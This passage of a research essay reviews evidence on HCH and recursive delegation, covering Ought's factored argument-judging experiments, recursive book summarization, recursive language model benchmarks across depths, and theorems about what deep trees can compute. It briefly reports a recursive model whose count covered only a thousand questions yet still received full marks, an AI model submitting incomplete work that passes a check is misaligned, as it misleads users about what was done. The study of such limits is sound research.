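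Other rules did worse on the same reviews. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, it was 55%, no better than at depth 0.

The method was this sensitive because judges who saw the same step often gave very different estimates, even though the depth-2 arguments had only about four steps on average. Judges also tended to believe what they read. The average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when the expert intended the claim to be false. All the judges found some of the true claims obvious, but no false claim struck all of them as obviously false.

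Part of this disagreement would disappear in HCH, where every node is the same person, but the copies would share that person's blind spots. A common blind spot among these judges was overlooking missing evidence. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, and found this mistake in eight of them.

### More steps to catch a mistake, and more to reject the truth

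Under the weakest-link rule, adding steps to an argument means more judges have to accept it, which helps screen out false claims but also makes it harder for true ones to pass.

Suppose a group of judges accepts a sound step 90% of the time and a flawed step 50% of the time, independently of the other steps. If every claim rests on three subclaims, Ought's depth-1 tree has one step, a depth-2 tree has four and a depth-3 tree has 13. If a false claim has exactly one flawed step, the results are:

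| Depth | Steps | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 2 | 4 | 66% | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 13 | 25% | 14% | 64% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of true and false claims. The deeper trees accept fewer false claims, but only because they accept fewer claims of any kind. An accepted claim is no more likely to be true at depth 3 than at depth 1, because the extra steps are all sound and mistakenly rejecting them lowers the acceptance rates of true and false claims by the same proportion.

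Depth helps if it makes a flaw easier to see or forces a false argument to contain several flaws. With three flawed steps instead of one, a depth-2 tree would accept only 11% of false claims, and 85% of the accepted claims would be true. When spelled out in more detail, a lie about a film review may need several false subclaims or just one small leap like the one in the Chinese example.

Ought's data weakly suggest that a tree's weakest step helps distinguish false claims from true ones. Nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. This fits the hope that an argument for a false claim will have a weak point somewhere. But all of these trees had depth 2, so the comparison doesn't show that weak points become easier to find as trees grow.

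The method also made the opposite error at depth 2, rejecting 12 of the 24 true claims with the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. If the steps were independent, each step in a true argument would have passed about 85% of the time. At that rate, a 13-step tree for a true claim would pass only about 12% of the time.

That projection is probably too pessimistic, because the experts' mistakes in writing claims and choosing evidence contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, and better quality control could prevent some of them. In six cases the evidence was too indirect for a small tree, as when a reviewer's approval is clear from a whole paragraph but not from any single sentence. Ought expected larger trees to help with these. The rejections therefore give reasons to expect both better and worse results at greater depth, and Ought published no comparison of the depths under one fixed rule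 that would show which effect is larger.

Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would eventually judge a wider range of claims more reliably than a depth-2 tree. A depth-5 tree with three subclaims per claim would have 121 steps. Under the weakest-link rule, it would accept 90% of true claims only if judges wrongly rejected no more than about one sound step in 1,150. An experiment with 49 trees and four to eight judges per step is too small to establish a rate that low.

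But HCH doesn't have to use this rule. A node that receives one doubtful subanswer can ask another copy to look into it, or decide that the other evidence is enough. In the Chinese example, the third subclaim could be false without making the main claim any less likely. A more forgiving rule would reject fewer true claims, but it would let a dishonest expert make up for a false step with several irrelevant true ones.

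### Why the experiments with people ended

Ought's appendix lists many improvements for a future experiment. In the original experiment, the same person had written each claim and the argument for it, and knew what Ought hoped to learn. Some participants judged several steps of one tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said it had affected them. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment. For the next experiment, Ought wanted to fix the rules in advance, keep the amount of text equal at every depth and perhaps start with something simpler, such as arithmetic.

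Ought did not run another round of these experiments. It later wrote that it had wrapped them up at the end of 2019, shortly before the results came out in Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai later commented on the post to ask whether it had been the final update. The results didn't seem very conclusive to him, and he could find nothing more recent.

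Size was only part of the explanation. While the experiments were running, Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, defended keeping them small because it is easy to do busywork that doesn't bear on the question. The setup was changing from week to week, and he thought freezing it to scale up would have been a mistake. In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, a team member described a deeper problem. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or they should have simplified the task further. Their findings seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task".

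Rohin Shah had a reason not to conclude too much from such failures. He thought Ought had tended to pick tests whose success would support a case for safety, not tests whose failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work. One such test asked people with little time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah didn't expect a small group to succeed without extra help, such as automating some of the work, and he thought iterated amplification might work even if no group ever succeeded.

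His point is strong for the textbook exercise, which might need a tree far larger than any group of people could run. It is weaker for the film reviews, where Ought had chosen claims that a small tree could support. The mixed result there is some evidence that checking isolated steps is harder than it looks, at least for people who have little training and see only quotes. It doesn't show whether the difficulty would grow or shrink in trees even three layers deeper.

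Ought turned to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts and later helped them search and summarize research papers. Stuhlmüller saw Elicit as the natural continuation of the human experiments, now that language models could do the human participants' work. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still called forecasting a proving ground for delegating thought to machines. By 2022, the team was describing how Elicit might find out whether a medical study was double-blind. It would check whether the study's participants and researchers knew who got the treatment, then whether there was a placebo, and eventually whether a single paragraph mentioned a placebo. Others have since automated the judging of arguments too. *ART* (2026) builds trees of supporting and attacking arguments and has a language model compare them in pairs, from the bottom up.

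## Language models that call themselves: from book summaries to recursion at depth two

While Ought was building Elicit, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI put a language model at every node of a tree and had it summarize novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). They wanted to train a model on work that people can hardly check. A labeler needed more than twelve hours on average to read one book, so the team could never have collected many judgments of whole-book summaries. The tree let people judge one short piece at a time. Christiano, who managed the team with Jan Leike, had tried a similar idea on algorithmic puzzles three years earlier.

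### Two hundred passages and one summary

The model was a version of GPT-3, which could take in about 1,500 words at once. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined neighboring summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and the same model summarized each group. They repeated this until only one summary remained, which usually took three layers above the passages, or a tree of depth 3.

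The program did all the splitting and the nodes generated no subquestions, so the tree tests only whether a model can combine subanswers. Its nodes also had more context than nodes in HCH, since each node's input included as many earlier summaries from its own layer as would fit.

Labelers wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries so that the team could reward the kind labelers preferred. At first they worked only on a tree of depth 1, made up of ten to thirteen passages from the opening of each book and the node that combines them. Models trained only on these trees summarized whole books about as well as models trained on nodes from the full tree, so a skill learned at depth 1 carried over to depth 3. It probably helped that every node had much the same task of shortening a text.

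The team tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for it to have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and scored the others from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. The model's summaries still scored well below the human ones on average, and they often read like lists of events.

The scores for whole books were also significantly lower than the scores for any single kind of node. Labelers judged each node's summary only against the text that node received. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. This is an invitation to dance, but that is clear only from the rest of the chapter, and the model wrote that she had been asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler one layer up would see only that sentence, and would have to mark a summary that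 repeated it as accurate. Every node can therefore get good marks while the summary at the top is wrong. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting labelers consult the original text, but their models couldn't read enough at once, and it would have complicated the software.

Many mistakes never reach the top because the higher layers drop most of what the bottom layer writes, whether true or false. Two hundred maximum-length passage summaries would total about 19,000 words, while the final summary could have fewer than 300. The nodes don't always keep the important parts. One version of the model, trained only to imitate human summaries, wrote nine summaries of Barack Obama's memoir. In the one that labelers rated highest, two of the eight sentences are about a woman named Laura who has breast cancer. A theme can also disappear without any node making a mistake, for example if a love affair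 builds up through details that are each too small for a chapter summary.

Conditions were also harder for nodes near the top. Each round of training changed the summaries they received, so their input always differed from the text they had trained on. Wu and colleagues thought this shift was most severe high in the tree, though they didn't measure it systematically. The quality of the summaries fell from layer to layer, and labelers agreed with one another less when the text was incoherent, so they also became less reliable toward the top. This may be one reason training on the whole tree disappointed the team. The last large model they trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before, though they couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck.

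### A text that the model handles without reading it

A fixed program can cut up a novel, but it can't split up most questions. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model write the program. Their aim was practical. Language models can read only so much at once, and their answers get worse as the text grows, even before it reaches that limit. A recursive language model avoids the problem as follows:

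1. The system stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to get at the rest.
2. The model writes code, for example to print a few lines or to cut the text into pieces.
3. The code can send a piece and a question to a fresh call of a language model, and store the answer in another variable. A loop of a few lines can do this for thousands of pieces.
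4. The model sees the beginning of whatever the code printed and writes more code.
5. When the model marks a text or a variable as its final answer, the system returns it to the user.

The stored text works like a pointer in strong HCH, because the top node can pass around material it never reads. Each fresh call also has an isolated context that contains only what the code sends.

In one task, the model had to determine whether more of 3,182 trivia questions called for a number or for a description of something abstract. A keyword search can't settle this, so the model's code sent the questions in batches to fresh model calls, had them assign categories, and counted the results. The answer was right, but one of the counts covered only the first thousand questions, although the instructions ruled out estimates. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives full marks whether or not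 the count was complete, so its scores are weak evidence of whether the system did what the user asked.

By default, these systems have a depth limit of 1, so the fresh calls are ordinary ones that can't delegate. With a limit of 2, those calls can have their own Python sessions and make further calls, and each higher limit adds another level. In a later version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues tried limits from 0 to 3, where 0 means that the model has the Python session but can't make any calls. They tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. The scores below are out of 100.

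| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, categorizing and counting | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5, finding all matching pairs | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |
| GPT-5, searching 1,000 documents | 88 | 91.3 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-5, questions about computer code | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Qwen3-Coder, categorizing and counting | 43.5 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| Qwen3-Coder, finding all matching pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19 | 21.1 |
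| Qwen3-Coder, searching 1,000 documents | 46 | 44.7 | 68 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about computer code | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |

Delegation clearly helps on some tasks. Without the Python session, GPT-5 scored 44 on the counting task (OOLONG). It scored zero on the document search because the documents didn't fit into its context.

The results in the table are less encouraging about prediction. Qwen3-Coder's scores at depths 0 and 1 suggested that another layer would improve counting and leave document search about the same, but at depth 2 the counting score fell by almost half and the search score rose by 23 points. For GPT-5, the trend from depth 0 to depth 1 predicted the right direction at depth 2, but not at depth 3 on the questions about code. Some of this may be noise, since there were only 50 counting tasks and 20 pair tasks. The depths are also upper limits, and the model decides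 how much of the allowed depth to use.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's lower average at greater depth to syntax errors. It makes more of them than GPT-5, and with a higher depth limit the new calls also write code, so they can fail in the same way. But the average over the four tasks fell by less than two points between depths 1 and 3, and the explanation doesn't fit the document search, where Qwen3-Coder gained the most. Errors may do less harm there because most documents are irrelevant, so many calls can fail and the system can still find the answer. When counting, nearly every line matters, so each failed call makes the total wrong.

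The GPT-5 results also come from a tree that mixes two models, because the fresh calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini to save money. In HCH terms, Hugh is consulting someone less capable than himself, so the results might understate what copies of GPT-5 could do for each other.

More layers can't help if the top node doesn't use the subanswers it receives. In the first step of one run on the pair task, Qwen3-Coder's code assembled a complete list from the subanswers. The model then checked the list and started over, repeating the whole process five times. When the system prompted it for a final answer, the model wrote a new, incorrect one without using the stored list.

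### Advice on how to delegate

Shah had guessed that the relay players would have done better with an agreed protocol, and Wentworth had replied that somebody should test this on people. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar on a model. They gave GPT-5.2 long problems with interdependent parts and allowed a recursion depth of 1. In some runs, they also told the top node how to divide the work. It was to do no reasoning itself, copy every known value into the subquestions word for word, and check each answer before using it, for instance with a second call.

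| GPT-5.2 | All problems | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7% | 26% |
| With fresh calls | 50.6% | 5.6% |
| With fresh calls and instructions | 65.6% | 32% |

The option to delegate made the model much worse at mathematics when it had no instructions, but with instructions the model did better than the plain model in every subject. Giving the plain model similar advice about dividing a problem, without fresh calls, lowered its overall score to 28.6%, so the gain came from combining instructions with delegation.

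That supports Shah. It also partly supports Wentworth, because people had to design the protocol for this type of problem. In HCH, the person at the nodes would have to come up with such protocols, or get them from the designers, for questions nobody had seen in advance.

### Twenty questions at depth two

The first version of the recursive language model paper left greater recursion depths to future work. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) tested them with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang had the models find a phrase or number hidden in a long irrelevant text and do the OOLONG counting task.

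| Model and task | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, retrieval | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, retrieval | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

DeepSeek's average time per retrieval question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2. Wang concluded that deeper recursion makes models "overthink".

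One retrieval question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. At depth 2, DeepSeek answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. These were not the numbers hidden in the text. Wang explains the error by saying that the recursive calls had become disconnected from the text. The question was also badly worded, since it asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like a placeholder for a missing name, but the plain model had found the right number every time.

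This failure matters for HCH because the answer looks reasonable. The copy below has answered a sensible question, but not the one its parent asked. A parent that reads only the subanswer sees a list of real magic numbers, stated confidently, and has no reason to doubt it.

Other failures were more about format. Kimi K2 was asked for "Answer:" followed by a number, and it returned the line of Python that would have printed it. DeepSeek spent twelve minutes on a question that needed a one-line comparison, and produced an essay with numbered steps. A person reading these subanswers could usually still find the result, so these failures are weaker evidence about HCH than the nuclear physics is.

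Output format also explains why the plain DeepSeek model scored zero on OOLONG. It wrote long explanations instead of the short answer that the scoring program required. Wang found from the output that the model had worked out the answers, so the jump from 0% to 42.1% doesn't show that delegation helped it reason. With more lenient scoring, the plain model might have beaten both recursive versions, as the plain Kimi K2 model did.

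The evidence on depth is weaker than it looks in the table, because Wang ran each condition only once, with 20 questions. DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. On OOLONG, the drop from depth 1 to depth 2 was less than two questions for DeepSeek and less than one for Kimi K2, and Kimi K2 lost nothing on retrieval. Differences this small could easily be chance. DeepSeek's fall from 100% to 70% is less likely to be, since a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But that comparison is between a plain model and one with both a Python session and two layers of delegation, so the session may have caused some of the drop.

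Wang also chose texts that the plain models could read in one go, which removes the main reason to delegate. The results are good evidence that adding recursion to a model that doesn't need it can make things worse, but weak evidence that depth 2 is worse than depth 1 in general. GPT-5's results suggest otherwise, as do those in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to delegate.

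### What another layer adds and what it costs

Stanford University's *Recursive Language Models* slides, which share a title with the earlier paper, summarize a theoretical result that favors deeper trees. With enough depth, recursive systems that made no mistakes could solve any problem that a computer can solve, and the context for each call could be far smaller than the whole problem requires. At depth 1, they could solve only problems that take up to about S² steps, where S is the size of one context. Roughly, one context has room for S subquestions, and each subquestion gets a fresh context that allows S steps of work.

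Real systems make mistakes, and Christiano had compared HCH to computing on faulty hardware. Theorists since John von Neumann have studied how such hardware can still work, and the usual answer is redundancy, where several components do the same job so that one can fail without spoiling the result. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that trees of agents lack this protection because the children of a node do different jobs. A wider tree gets more done but has no redundancy, and if the parent needs every subanswer, a single mistake spoils the result.

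Every node then has to succeed, as under the weakest-link rule for Ought's arguments. If each node asks three subquestions and does its own work correctly 99% of the time, a tree of depth 1 gives the right answer 96% of the time, and a tree of depth 5, which has 364 nodes, does so less than 3% of the time.

Few tasks tolerate so little error. The document search can still succeed after losing many branches, and a novel's summary can still be useful after losing most of its sentences. A node in HCH can also ask the same question twice, but a second answer helps only if the copies don't make the same mistakes. One of the larger studies of recursive agents suggests that they often do.

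*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) presents DOLORES, an agent that splits a task into small programs. Each program can run ordinary code, call a language model for a quick judgment, or pass a harder part to a fresh copy of DOLORES. The researchers compared it with four other systems, including the recursive language model of Zhang and colleagues, on four benchmarks and with three models. DOLORES came first in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but its scores were low, between 0.08 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

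DOLORES also used about 13 times as much text as the others. To check whether this fully explained its better results, the researchers ran the best competitor on each benchmark many times, until it had used as much text as DOLORES, and took the most common answer. This changed the competitor's score by at most 0.024. Separate runs tended to make correlated errors, so voting rarely recovered the right answer. Dividing the work differently helped much more than adding copies of the same worker.

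Such an agent could delegate forever, which was Richard Kennaway's worry about HCH, but this didn't happen in any of the 14,148 runs. The average maximum depth of a run was 2.9. Only 12 runs went deeper than 10, and all of them finished. One of the three models never went past 7.

That answers Kennaway for these models and tasks, but it is little evidence of how well deep trees work. The figures show how deep the runs went, not how many of the deep ones gave right answers. Even with that information, comparing the accuracy of deep and shallow runs would be misleading, because the deepest runs were probably those in which the task was unusually hard or something had gone wrong. A fair test would give the same tasks to the same agent under different limits, as in the comparison of GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder.

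People had again done an important part of the work. For each benchmark, the researchers made up two or three similar tasks, talked through how they would solve them, and turned this into five to ten examples of how to split a problem. Without the examples, the one model they tested scored about 70% lower on average. When given general principles for splitting tasks instead, it did slightly worse than with no guidance at all. The instructions for GPT-5.2 had worked much better, but that was a stronger model, and its instructions included sample code for most of the steps.

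Everyday use is unlikely to supply the missing evidence about depth. The DOLORES researchers advise anyone who deploys the system to set a limit, such as 10 layers. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which every helper has the same tools as its parent and can start its own helpers, with a default depth limit of 3. These limits are sensible precautions against runaway costs, but they also keep everyday use from producing trees of depth 40.

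### Models, people or reasoning itself

In 2026, Wei Dai asked what the modest success of such methods implies about HCH. Language models had learned from almost everything people have written, yet they didn't seem to reason well enough for iterated amplification to raise them to arbitrary levels of ability. AI companies relied mainly on a different method, which has a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check and reinforces the successful attempts. If the models' reasoning did fall short, Dai saw three possible explanations. The defect might be specific to language models, or it might lie in human reasoning, in which case HCH was never going to work. Or perhaps no reasoner can reach arbitrary levels of ability just by consulting itself.

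The experiments give some support to the first explanation. GPT-5 gained from a second and third layer on the pair task and Qwen3-Coder gained nothing, so at least part of the limit lay in the model. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-3's mistake about the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* doesn't seem to come from a defect in the model, because a careful person who had read only that passage might well have made it too.

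One commenter thought that language models had a fixable flaw, and that HCH would face another obstacle because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. Hugh's copies can't deduce the price of a gearbox, and phoning a garage would take less effort than running a million copies. Chaotic systems such as the weather are worse, because tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, however good the reasoning is.

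The same commenter thought the companies' preferred method included something like amplification. A model takes a long time to solve a problem, then learns to solve it faster, so it can attempt harder ones. Another participant agreed but expected limits, because a model needs a good sense of which approaches are promising before it can search a large space of ideas. A model can learn this from the many checkable examples in mathematics and programming, at least up to human level and somewhat beyond it.

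A third reply was about what gets lost between copies. Someone who thinks about a problem for a month builds up intuitions about it and about similar problems, but in HCH those intuitions have to fit into the text that one copy sends to another. The same loss appeared when agents left each other 300-character notes. The commenter thought that language models have a related weakness, since they don't keep learning as they work.

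A tree can extract only so much from what its nodes know, so if evidence is the bottleneck, extra layers should eventually stop improving the answers to many questions. Testers might see the improvement level off at a depth they can reach, which would help them forecast how good the answers can get. The answers could still get worse at greater depths, because a tree can pass on mistakes even after extra layers stop yielding anything new.

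## Trained on shallow recursion, tested on deep recursion: a case where prediction works

For GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, scores at one depth poorly predicted scores at the next, and Wang's models mostly did a little worse with two layers than with one. *How Recursive Language Models Generalize* describes a case where behavior at small depths did predict behavior at larger ones. Yang, Li and colleagues trained a small network on short, shallow calculations and tested it on much longer and deeper ones.

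### One calculation, two views

The researchers chose arithmetic in which only the last digit counts, so doubling 7 gives 4. A simple problem is add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Some functions call themselves, so a short expression can unfold into a long, deeply nested calculation. For example, accum_sum(9, 0) adds the whole numbers from 9 down to 1 by calling itself nine more times.

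Two learners had to carry out such calculations step by step. Both were six-layer transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, but far smaller. The full-trace learner wrote every step into one growing record and could read all of it, as language models do when they reason in a chain of thought. The isolated learner started a new record for each subproblem, could read only that record, and passed only the answer back to the record where the subproblem arose.

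On the example above, the isolated learner takes five steps:

| Step | What it can see | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add(square(double(2)), 1) | A call for square(double(2)) |
| 2 | square(double(2)) | A call for double(2) |
| 3 | double(2) | The answer 4 |
| 4 | square(double(2)) and the returned 4 | The answer 6 |
| 5 | add(square(double(2)), 1) and the returned 6 | The answer 7 |

The full-trace learner goes through the same steps in one line: add(square(double(2)), 1), call square(double(2)), call double(2), answer 4, answer 6, answer 7. When it writes the 7, its context still includes the 4 from the doubling, whereas the isolated learner is given only the 6, which is all it needs. A node in weak HCH works under the same conditions as the isolated learner.

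### Past the training limit

To test the effect of length, the researchers trained both learners on calculations whose full record was at most 595 tokens (digits, function names, brackets and similar symbols). They stopped training when each learner got at least 99% of new calculations of that size right, then tested both on longer ones.

| Length of the full record | Isolated learner | Full-trace learner |
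|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Most answers are digits, so the full-trace learner ended up doing about as well as someone who guesses.

The researchers tested depth separately. The training calculations had at most ten levels (the top page plus nine layers of delegation), while the test calculations went to 22 levels and beyond. The isolated learner's accuracy stayed high at every depth tested, but the full-trace learner's fell steadily as the nesting got deeper.

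The two learners scored almost the same up to the training limit, but one stayed reliable at twice that length, while the other was failing well before that point. A tester who compared them only up to the limit would have had no reason to prefer either. To predict the difference, the tester would have had to know what information each learner had access to.

A tester who extrapolated from the early scores would have been too optimistic even about the isolated learner. It got 99.6% of the calculations right at 1.5 to 2 times the limit. Calculations at 3 to 5 times the limit are a little over twice as long, so at the same rate of mistakes per step it should have got about 99% of them right, but it got 92.4%. Beyond five times the limit, some pages were wider than the widest page in training, which held 115 tokens. When the researchers excluded calculations with such pages, accuracy rose from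 76.4% to 85.0%, so the learner got 15% of these remaining calculations wrong for some other reason. In the depth test, no page was wider than those in training.

### Shortcuts in plain view

The full-trace learner could have used the right method. Yang and colleagues proved that a chain-of-thought network need only be larger by a constant factor to reconstruct the isolated page from the full record and apply the same rule. With enough training examples, the full-trace learner also matched the isolated learner on new problems like those in training. But the full record contained other patterns that fitted the training problems just as well, and some were easier to learn.

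To show this, the researchers planted such patterns. In one set of problems, the calculation takes a subproblem's answer, z, squares it twice, and then adds a number that brings the total back to z. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 1 (the last digit of 81), and adding 2 gives 3 again. In training, a learner could therefore be right every time by copying z from the record. For the test, the researchers changed the added number. If it is 5 instead of 2, the right answer is 6, but a learner that copies still answers 3.

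The full-trace learner gave the copied answer in 92.7% of the test problems and the correct answer in 7.0%. The isolated learner got 87.3% right. Its page for the addition contained the 1 but never the 3, and it couldn't recover the 3 from the 1 because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice. Across six planted patterns, the full-trace learner got at most 15% of the test problems right, while the isolated learner got at least 86% right.

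The researchers had left out patterns that the isolated learner could see in its own input, because it could learn those too. Isolation protects a node from misleading cues elsewhere in the tree, but not from those in its question or subanswers.

### Right at any depth, for steps already seen

A short argument explains why the isolated learner holds up. Write x for the complete record at some point in a calculation, and Π(x) for the part on the current page. Suppose the right next step depends only on the page, so that it equals g(Π(x)) for some rule g. The isolated learner also reads only the page, so its response has the form h(Π(x)). If two records x and x′ have the same current page, then Π(x) = Π(x′), and therefore

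h(Π(x′)) = h(Π(x)).

The right next step is also the same in both cases. So if the learner responded correctly to x in training, it responds correctly to x′, regardless of what surrounds the page or how deep the page is in the tree. Yang and colleagues call this property invariance. They also proved that a full-trace learner biased toward short rules violates invariance whenever some shortcut is shorter than the shortest correct rule that uses only the page.

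The argument extends to whole trees. If every page in a deep calculation also came up in training, and the learner got all of those pages right, the deep calculation comes out right too, but there is no guarantee if it includes new pages.

This task produces few of them because only the last digit counts. An answer from twenty layers down is a digit from 0 to 9, "true" or "false", just like an answer from two layers down. With ordinary arithmetic, the factorial of 9 would be 362,880, and a few more multiplications would produce numbers longer than any in training. Keeping only the last digit probably did a lot to make depth harmless.

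Other work also suggests that splitting up a nested problem helps. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) describes a method that uses one model to find a part of an expression that is ready to solve and another to replace it with its value. With this method, accuracy fell less at depths beyond those in training. By contrast, *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* reports that general language models struggled with deeply nested logic even after extra training on it, and that small errors spread along the chain of reasoning.

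### Invariance in a tree of people

HCH has invariance by definition, because every node is the same person and sees only its own page. The copy of Hugh who prices the gearbox can't tell how deep in the tree he is. This is also mildly reassuring about faithfulness, because a node that doesn't know its depth can't behave well in shallow trees and differently in deep ones. The exception is when the wording of its question reveals the depth.

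Nothing guarantees that the copies in a deep HCH tree will read the same kinds of text as those in a shallow one. Unfamiliar subanswers reach the top of a deep tree, and the subquestions may also change as each copy narrows or rewords what it received, or moves into a field that a shallow tree never touches. The arithmetic learner could receive only a dozen possible answers, whereas a copy of Hugh can receive any text that another copy might write.

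Testers could at least compare the questions and answers that appear in trees of depth 2 with those in trees of depth 3. If each extra layer keeps adding new kinds of message, good results on the old kinds are weak evidence about the next layer. If the messages stop changing, extrapolating is better supported, though a rare new message could still turn up in deeper trees.

The arithmetic result also depends on each question containing everything needed to answer it. The square of 4 ends in 6 whatever the larger problem is. But whether Hugh should keep his old car depends partly on the icy road, and a copy whose question omits the road may give the same wrong advice at every depth. Invariance would make that mistake predictable, provided someone noticed it in a shallow tree.

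### What trees of fixed depth can't compute

As a tree gets deeper, it might keep doing correctly what it did at small depths, and it might also do things that no shallow tree can. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves several theorems about this second possibility for idealized models that call themselves.

Let S be the number of symbols that fit into one context, including the input. The theorems use two standard classes of problems:

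- SPACE(S) contains the problems that a computer can solve with a memory of about S symbols, however long it takes.
- TIME(2^O(S)) contains the problems that a computer can solve within 2^(cS) steps, for some constant c, however much memory it uses.

Every problem in SPACE(S) is also in TIME(2^O(S)), because a memory of S symbols has only about 2^(cS) possible states, and a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever. The reverse is probably false. In 2^(cS) steps, a machine can write far more than S symbols and read any of them later.

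| Layers of delegation | What contexts of size S can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Everything that takes up to about S steps, and nothing that takes more than about S² |
| Any fixed number | The problems in SPACE(S) |
| Unlimited | The problems in TIME(2^O(S)) |

(The paper counts the top context as depth 1, so its depth 1 means no delegation. The Stanford slides give S² as the limit at depth 1 and probably count the same way.)

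A single context can also solve everything in SPACE(S) if the model periodically summarizes its work and deletes the old text. Adding a fixed number of recursion layers doesn't enlarge this class of problems, because a machine can work through the tree one branch at a time. It has to remember at most three contexts for a tree of depth 2 and at most 41 for a tree of depth 40, so the memory it needs is only a constant multiple of S.

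By this standard, a depth of 40 counts as shallow. The theorems don't show that a tree of depth 40 can solve a kind of problem that a tree of depth 2 can't. A tree can go beyond SPACE(S) only if its depth grows with the size of the problem, and the construction in the proof may need as many layers as the computation has steps.

That construction shows what the extra layers are for. Suppose a computation runs for so long that no context could hold everything it writes in memory. A node wants to know which symbol is in memory cell p at time t. It proceeds as follows:

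1. If t is 0, the node reads the answer off the input.
2. Otherwise, it asks a copy which cell the machine was at one step earlier.
3. If the machine was at some other cell, cell p can't have changed, so the node asks what was in cell p one step earlier.
4. If the machine was at cell p, the node asks which state the machine was in and which symbol it was reading. It then looks up in the machine's rules what the machine wrote.

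Each copy stores the input and a few numbers, such as t and p, rather than the whole memory. Forty binary digits are enough to number a trillion steps, but the tree for a computation that long may be a trillion layers deep. The copies also repeatedly work out the same facts, so the number of calls can grow like 4ᵗ. For a thousand-step computation, that bound has about 600 digits. Saving answers for reuse would cut the work enormously, but neither the basic model nor weak HCH has anywhere to save them. Strong HCH could use its shared memory.

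*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a 2020 post, argues for a similar result about HCH itself. It claims that weak HCH reaches EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. The same writer had earlier proved only that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Most theorists believe that EXP is larger than PSPACE. If they are right, trees that can go as deep as they need to can solve some problems that trees of any fixed depth can't. Shallow experiments can't show that ability, so their failures on such problems are no evidence against deep trees. This gives some support to Shah's view that a very large tree could use strategies that no small group can. It also means that shallow experiments can't reveal everything a deep tree might be able to do, including things we wouldn't want it to do.

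As with Christiano's chess procedure, someone could still know in advance that such a tree would answer correctly, because the proof gives a complete rule for every node.

### From exact machines to people

People have no such rule. The theorems assume the network does exact arithmetic, and they show that a suitable network exists, but training might not find it. So the theorems describe what a tree could compute if every node followed the right procedure. They don't show that Hugh and his copies would discover that procedure, stick to it, or keep trying to save him money.

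Errors in subtasks are another obstacle. Yang and colleagues caution that they may spread and corrupt the final answer, especially as recursion gets deeper. They add that a single chain of thought of the same length runs the same risk, and that isolating subtasks helps a little. A subtask's intermediate reasoning is discarded when it ends, so mistakes in that reasoning can't directly affect other parts of the tree. However, a wrong answer still goes up to the parent, without the reasoning that might have exposed the mistake.

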